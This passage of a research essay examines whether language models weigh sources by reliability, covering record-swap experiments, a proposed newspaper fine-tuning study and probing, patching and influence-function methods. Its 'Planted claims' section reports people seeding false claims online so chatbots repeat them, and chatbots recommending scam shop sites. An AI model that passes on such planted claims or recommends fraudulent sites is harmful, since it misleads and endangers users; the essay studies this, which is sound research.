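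Qwen3.8-27B almost always named the better observer and never changed its choice, whereas GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. GPT-5.4 named the better observer every time, but its answers depended far more on whether the evidence was independent. Qwen3.5-27B's answers depended more on which claim came last than on who had been right more often.

Some of these differences may be due to settings, since Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen and InternVL models without reasoning but used the providers' own settings for the commercial ones. Naming the better observer is also a fairly easy test of what a model knows about the records. In a follow-up, Qwen3.8-27B correctly gave both observers' exact scores only 36% of the time.

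Repetition had much less effect here than in the experiment with government and social media tables. Repeating a report changed most models' choices by less than five points, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points towards the repeated claim and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points away from it. A report based on a separate record usually had a much larger effect, up to 75 points in GPT-5.4. The reports here stated which original record they came from, which may have made repeats easier to recognise. The models were also mostly newer, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

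Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. They restated the relevant facts just before the question, which raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger did not reliably change the effect further. They then added a principle telling the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. The effect rose to 64.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 65.0 in Qwen3.6-27B.

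The track records still had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, less than one point throughout. But the principle made it more sensitive to whether reports came from separate records, raising that effect from 36 to 58 points. All three models still answered perfectly when a trusted check settled the question, so the additions had not made them worse at reading the evidence.

### Is it an error to ignore the better source?

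No answer in the swap experiment counts as correct, because nothing in the case settles where the binder is. A careful reader could even make the same choice after the swap. The cases include a trusted record of the binder's earlier location, and the observers' evidence only partly identifies which binder they saw. Suppose a reader thinks the earlier record makes the upper cabinet four times as likely as the lower one. She also thinks there is an even chance that each observer saw a different binder, in which case the report tells her nothing. If the better observer is right seven times in eight about the correct binder, that report multiplies the odds by

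$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac78 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 2.2$$

The other observer is right half the time, so that observer's report doesn't change the odds. When the better observer says "upper", the odds in favour of the upper cabinet are 8.8 to 1. After the swap they are 1.8 to 1, which still favours the upper cabinet, so she chooses it again. Her confidence has dropped from 90% to 65%, but a choice between two cabinets can't show this drop.

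A model's confidence may change with the source even when its choices don't. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, how confident they were in their answers to science questions. Both reported more confidence when supporting evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post or an individual, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

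Always following the better observer isn't necessarily good judgement either. GPT-6 Sol might do so even when that observer is only slightly better or the evidence on the other side is strong. The swap tested only one size of advantage.

The best evidence that some models were neglecting the track records is how easily their choices changed. Restating the facts changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices but gave it no new evidence. If it had already considered the records and found them too weak to matter, its choices should have stayed the same. The larger change after the principle is weaker evidence, because the principle mentioned past reliability first and the model may simply have followed the instruction.

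Impossible statistics and repeated tables are clearer cases of error. Whatever else a reader believes, an impossible interval is no reason to trust an estimate more, and a second copy of a user's table adds no independent evidence.

People also fail to use what they know about sources, as the Dutch psychiatrists did when they rated company-funded trials. In the research on advice, people on average responded only moderately to an adviser's quality. Some of the models were much more extreme, although an average across people can hide individuals who always or never follow the better adviser. Nobody has given people the same cases about binders and cabinets, so we can't compare them directly with the models.

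The reasons may also differ between people and models. Jacoby's students were too distracted to think about where they had seen a name, but the models were given the track records and had no distracting task. People are also swayed by precise numbers, but according to Pradhan and Goley, this effect breaks down when people can recognise that the precision is impossible.

### Planted claims

Outside the laboratory, people can get chatbots to repeat false claims by publishing them online. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater, a claim he had made up to show how easily this could be done.

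Fraudsters can benefit in the same way. Landymore reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity included a risky site, such as one impersonating a real shop, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands were more likely to lose out to these sites.

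Chatbots handled state propaganda better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

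The amount of competing information may explain the difference. Established news organisations publish corrections of well-known propaganda, so a chatbot that favours institutions will tend to side with the correction. But nobody had reason to publish a denial that a particular journalist was a hot-dog champion, and a fake shop may be one of the few pages about a small brand. Preferring better sources helps little when a bad source is the only one available. The chatbot would then have to doubt the claim because of who made it, or at least tell the user how little supports it.

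## How can source awareness in a model be tested?

When two sources are in a model's context, a researcher can swap them and see whether the answer changes. A claim that the model learned in training is harder to test, because its source is gone by the time anyone asks about it. Suppose a model read about the herbal tea only in a forum post, and now answers hesitantly that the tea may weaken the drug. Four hypotheses could explain the hesitation:

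- *No record.* The model learned the claim as it would have from any source and kept nothing of where it came from. It hesitates for some other reason, such as having read the claim only once.
- *Discounted learning.* Signs that the text came from a forum made training on it change the model's later answers less.
- *Stored trace.* The model learned the claim fully, along with some trace of the forum, and the trace lowers its confidence when it answers.
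- *Later inference.* The model kept no trace of the forum, but the claim sounds like something people write in forums, so the model treats it as a forum claim.

More than one of these could be true of the same model.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If a model keeps no record of where claims came from, it should treat two equally plausible and equally frequent claims alike, regardless of how reliable their sources were. A probe should find no information about the sources in the model's activations, so a researcher would have no such information to edit.

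Under discounted learning, the source matters only during training. Claims from a poor source should influence answers less, but the activations need not indicate the source when the model answers. If the model later learns that a trusted source invented its stories, this does not change what it has already learned.

A stored trace should be detectable when the model answers, and changing it should change the answer. Evidence that a source invented its stories should also weaken the claims the model learned from that source earlier. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this advantage to source tags in people. But if the trace records only a verdict, such as "doubtful", and not the source's identity, this evidence will have no effect, though editing the trace will still change the answer.

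Later inference depends on the content of the claim, so the model should show the same doubts about claims it has never read. It should also make predictable mistakes, such as distrusting a claim from a reference work because it sounds like a forum post.

### A worked experiment

An experiment with invented newspapers, adapted from the tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, could distinguish the four. All the numbers below are made up for illustration.

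In the first stage, a researcher fine-tunes a model on 2,000 short reports from each of two newspapers, the *Harrow Gazette* and the *Penmark Post*. Other documents confirm 95% of the *Gazette*'s claims but contradict half of the *Post*'s. The *Gazette* mostly covers harbours and the *Post* mostly railways.

In the second stage, the model reads 1,000 new claims, such as that the harbour at Orlen opened in 1931. Each newspaper prints half of the claims, split equally between harbours and railways, and no other document mentions them. Both newspapers use the same sentence patterns and print each of their claims in five wordings. The number of repetitions has to be equal because Schuster and colleagues found that a second copy of a weak source's claim can outweigh a better source. Each report names its newspaper at the start, so that the name can affect learning, and again at the end, so that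 the model can learn to recall it.

The researcher then asks questions that never name a newspaper, such as "Did the harbour at Orlen open in 1931?", and records the average probability the model assigns to "yes". Questions with a wrong year would reveal a model that says yes to everything.

Finally, the researcher repeats the experiment from the original model with the two papers' track records swapped, so that the *Post* is now the accurate one. The second-stage reports stay identical. If the model now treats the claim about Orlen differently, the difference can't be due to the claim's plausibility or style.

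| Illustrative result | *Gazette* claims accepted | *Post* claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Gazette* has the better record | 78% | 60% |
| *Post* has the better record | 66% | 72% |

The accurate paper leads by 18 points in one run and by 6 in the other. If *R* is the effect of the record and *N* is the advantage the *Gazette* gets from its name or from the particular claims it printed, then

$$R + N = 18, \qquad R - N = 6, \qquad \text{so} \quad R = 12, \; N = 6$$

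A researcher who ran only the first version would have overestimated the effect of the record by half.

Two runs are not enough. Everything in a run shares the same random starting conditions, so asking another thousand questions in the same run would not make up for having few runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used 20 runs with fresh tags. If 20 pairs of runs gave an average effect of 12 points with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error would be 10/√20, or about 2.2 points.

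A 12-point effect would rule out no record and later inference as complete explanations, since neither allows identical reports to have different effects. Further tests would separate the other two. These are invented results that would fit each hypothesis:

| Test | No record | Discounted learning | Stored trace | Later inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the paper's record | 0 points | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |
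| Extra acceptance of unread claims on the accurate paper's usual subject | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 12 points |
| Probe names the paper (chance is 50%) | 50% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Effect of the record after removing the trace the probe found | 0 points | 12 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Effect of the record after news that the accurate paper invented its stories | 0 points | 12 points | 1 point | 0 points |

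Under discounted learning, the model holds the *Post*'s claims less firmly, and a probe might identify the paper from that difference alone. To control for this, the researcher should add a run in which both papers have equally good records. This would remove the difference in firmness but leave any real trace of the paper.

Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because the model might never have learned which paper was accurate, or might have learned it but failed to use it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which uses invented informants with fixed accuracy records, credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these two failures. Asking the model after the first stage which paper is more accurate would help tell them apart. Too many reports could also hide an effect, as the 40,000 documents per claim may have done for Slocum and colleagues.

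The records could also make the model more or less suspicious in general. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating a source's authority from how persuasively it writes, and counting how often a model changes its answer when it has no reason to. In this experiment, claims without a newspaper's name would provide that count, because the records should not affect the model's answers about them.

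### Telling a tacit effect from an explicit report

A 12-point effect would show that the source influences the model's answers, but not that the model can say anything about the source. To find out, the researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation which paper printed each claim. Asking beforehand in the same conversation might act as a reminder, like the one that made Kelman and Hovland's listeners distrustful again.

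Suppose the model names the right paper 60% of the time. Under the correction for guessing that psychologists use for two sources (2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2), the model can identify the source of about 20% of the claims. If explicit memory produced the whole effect, the average difference on those claims would have to be 60 points for the average across all claims to reach 12. That is possible but unlikely, so most of the effect would probably be tacit.

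The model's mistakes about sources are more informative than its correct attributions. Suppose it attributes a claim from the accurate paper to the inaccurate one. If it reasons explicitly from the source it names, it should distrust the claim. If the effect is tacit, it should still accept the claim more readily because the claim came from the accurate paper.

The researcher should also compare answers that the model gives immediately with answers it gives after writing out its reasoning. An effect isn't tacit if it appears only when the model writes something like "the *Post* often gets dates wrong". Another method is to give instructions that oppose the influence being tested, much as Jacoby told his students that none of the names they had read were famous. *The SMeL Test* (2025) did this with sources in the context, telling models to ignore an unreliable one while writing a summary.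 In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. The model did not suppress this influence, though it may have misjudged which source to ignore.

A model that fails to name the source may still have access to it, because it may need training before it can report a trace, as in the training-order experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. A correct report isn't conclusive either. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a verbal report is behaviour and doesn't prove that the model has special access to its own workings. For example, a model could name the *Gazette* only because the claim concerns a harbour.

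### What probes recover and what models report

Probes can recover information long before a model can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), using a disturbance inside the model rather than a source. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences and added a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations for one of them, leaving the text unchanged, then asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations just before the model answered.

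Rubin and colleagues compared the probe with the model at several stages of training, using OLMo 3's published intermediate versions. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Version of the model | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model, disturbed six layers later | 83.1% | 37.7% |

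The early model carried almost perfect information about the disturbance but could not report it. The last row shows how much the result depends on the details of the test, since a researcher who tried only the disturbance in that row might have concluded that the finished model was bad at the task.

The comparison favours the probe, which trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. The disturbance was also four times the size of a typical activation, and a trace of a newspaper would probably be much weaker. For source memory, the result means that a model's failure to name the *Gazette* would be weak evidence that its activations carry no trace of it.

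The probe also found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in the untrained model, whose weights were still random, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The network's structure alone carried some of the information forward, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model has learned to track something.

### When a probe misleads

Some of a probe's success may come from what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. The random labels say nothing about grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They called the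 difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A more complex probe scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The complex probe's high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model because the probe could have learned almost any labelling.

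The same problem can arise with sources. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name or logo at the top. A probe separated four reputable outlets from four less reputable ones perfectly at every layer. Its success at the first layer was suspicious, because the model had barely begun to process the page. Probes could also learn random labels for the outlets with 64% accuracy, so the original probe had probably learned to recognise names, not reputations. Liao and Cao then trained a different probe to predict how credible the model would rate an outlet, and tested it on outlets left out of its training. That probe did best at layer 19 of 28.

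Random labels can't show whether a model uses what a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this as a main limitation of probing. He describes an experiment in which probes found a linguistic property in models' activations even though the property was no help with the task in the training data. A model might likewise carry a trace of the *Gazette* as a by-product of learning its reports, without the trace ever affecting an answer.

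### Changing the activations

To find out whether the trace matters, a researcher has to change it. *Causal tracing*, in the form that researchers call activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how far the answer moves:

$$T = \frac{\text{answer after copying} - \text{original answer}}{\text{donor's answer} - \text{original answer}}$$

*T* is 0 if copying the activations had no effect and 1 if it reproduced the whole difference. Suppose the model accepts a claim from the inaccurate paper with a probability of 63% and a similar claim from the accurate paper with a probability of 75%. If copying activations from the second claim to the first raises the first probability to 73%, *T* is 10/12, or 0.83.

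That wouldn't yet be evidence of a stored trace, because the copied activations might contain a firmer belief as well as a trace of the paper. The researcher should copy only the part that distinguished the papers in the run where their records were equal. Under discounted learning, copying that part should change nothing.

Liao and Cao used patching to find where Qwen2.5-VL-7B formed its judgement of an outlet. Copying activations from a page with the *Daily Mail*'s name to the same page with the *National Enquirer*'s name had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers, but the effect rose sharply at layer 19. The first probe's perfect score in the earliest layers therefore did not show where the model formed its judgement.

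Liao and Cao also tried *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Adding a direction associated with low credibility reduced the gap between reputable and less reputable outlets by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to how well an article supported its claims. It also affected seven outlets that they had not used to find the direction, though less strongly. This is good evidence that the model uses an outlet's reputation when it judges credibility.

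Their further conclusion, that the model trusts the outlet over the evidence, is less well supported. The outlet's name affected the model's judgement 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence did. But they asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and a sensible reader would answer that mainly from the name. Asking whether the article's claim was true would have been a better test. Instructing the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%, more than twice as much as steering did.

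Interventions can also give misleading results. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a strong enough change may just damage the model's overall performance. If steering removes the difference between the *Gazette* and the *Post*, the researcher should check that a random change of the same size doesn't remove it too, and that the model can still answer unrelated questions. An edit with no effect is hard to interpret, since the model may store the same information in several places.

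### Tracing claims to real training data

In the worked experiment, the researcher wrote the reports and knows where every claim came from. For a claim that a model learned in pretraining, someone first has to find out which documents taught it. *Influence functions* estimate how much the model's error on an answer would increase if a given document had been missing from the training data. The direct method would be to retrain the model once without each document, which would be far too expensive. For a document *z* and a question with its answer *q*, the estimate is proportional to

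$$I(z, q) = \nabla L_q^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L_z$$

This is the gradient comparison that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used for definitions and questions, corrected by the inverse of the Hessian matrix *H*. *H* describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, and its inverse emphasizes directions in which the weights can change with little effect on that error. *H* is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

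Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. An ordinary search for shared words was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact. But training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than training it on the search's passages. Many of TrackStar's passages did not state the fact and only reinforced general expectations, for example about common names. The document that most affects a model's answer may therefore not be the one that states the claim, although the two methods agreed more in larger models.

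Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions by retraining. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and trained a second model without them. For facts that only the first model had learned, they looked for the removed sentences among the ten that each method ranked as most influential. At best, 35% of the top ten were removed sentences in a general collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. For one grammatical pattern, the figure reached 86%. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two parts.

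Those sentences may have helped, but they would not show whether the model learned a fact from a reference work or a forum. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the figures could differ for larger models.

Copies cause another difficulty. If five pages repeat the same post about the tea, removing one may change almost nothing, so each page could receive a low score even though the model learned the claim from them together. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss such groups. Validating its scores required 270 retrained models, each with different sentences missing, which was feasible only because the models had about 67 million parameters.

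Searching the training text is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds long, distinctive phrases from a model's answer in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The tool sorts every position in the data by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Searching for phrases from an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds. The user can open a matching document and often see its web address.

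The tool works only for models with public training data, and it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code kept the true source from ranking first, except in short passages. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the claim from a paraphrase elsewhere.

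Text search is more reliable for checking whether a model could have read about something at all. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to count how often names appeared in the training data of OLMo 2. For rare facts, probes scored 84% and the models' own answers 54%, another sign that models carry information they don't express. When asked whether their own answers were right, the models scored 83% on material from their training data and 49%, about chance, on later events. Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers kept only those questions about later events that every model had failed in all 11 attempts.

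With a fully open model, a researcher could search for claims that appear equally often in the training data, some only in reference works and others only in forums, and compare how firmly the model holds them. A difference would not prove source awareness, because claims found only in forums are probably less plausible to begin with. To rule out that explanation, the researcher would have to continue training the model on new claims, randomly assigning each to a reference work or a forum and swapping the assignments between runs, as in the experiment with the *Gazette* and the *Post*.
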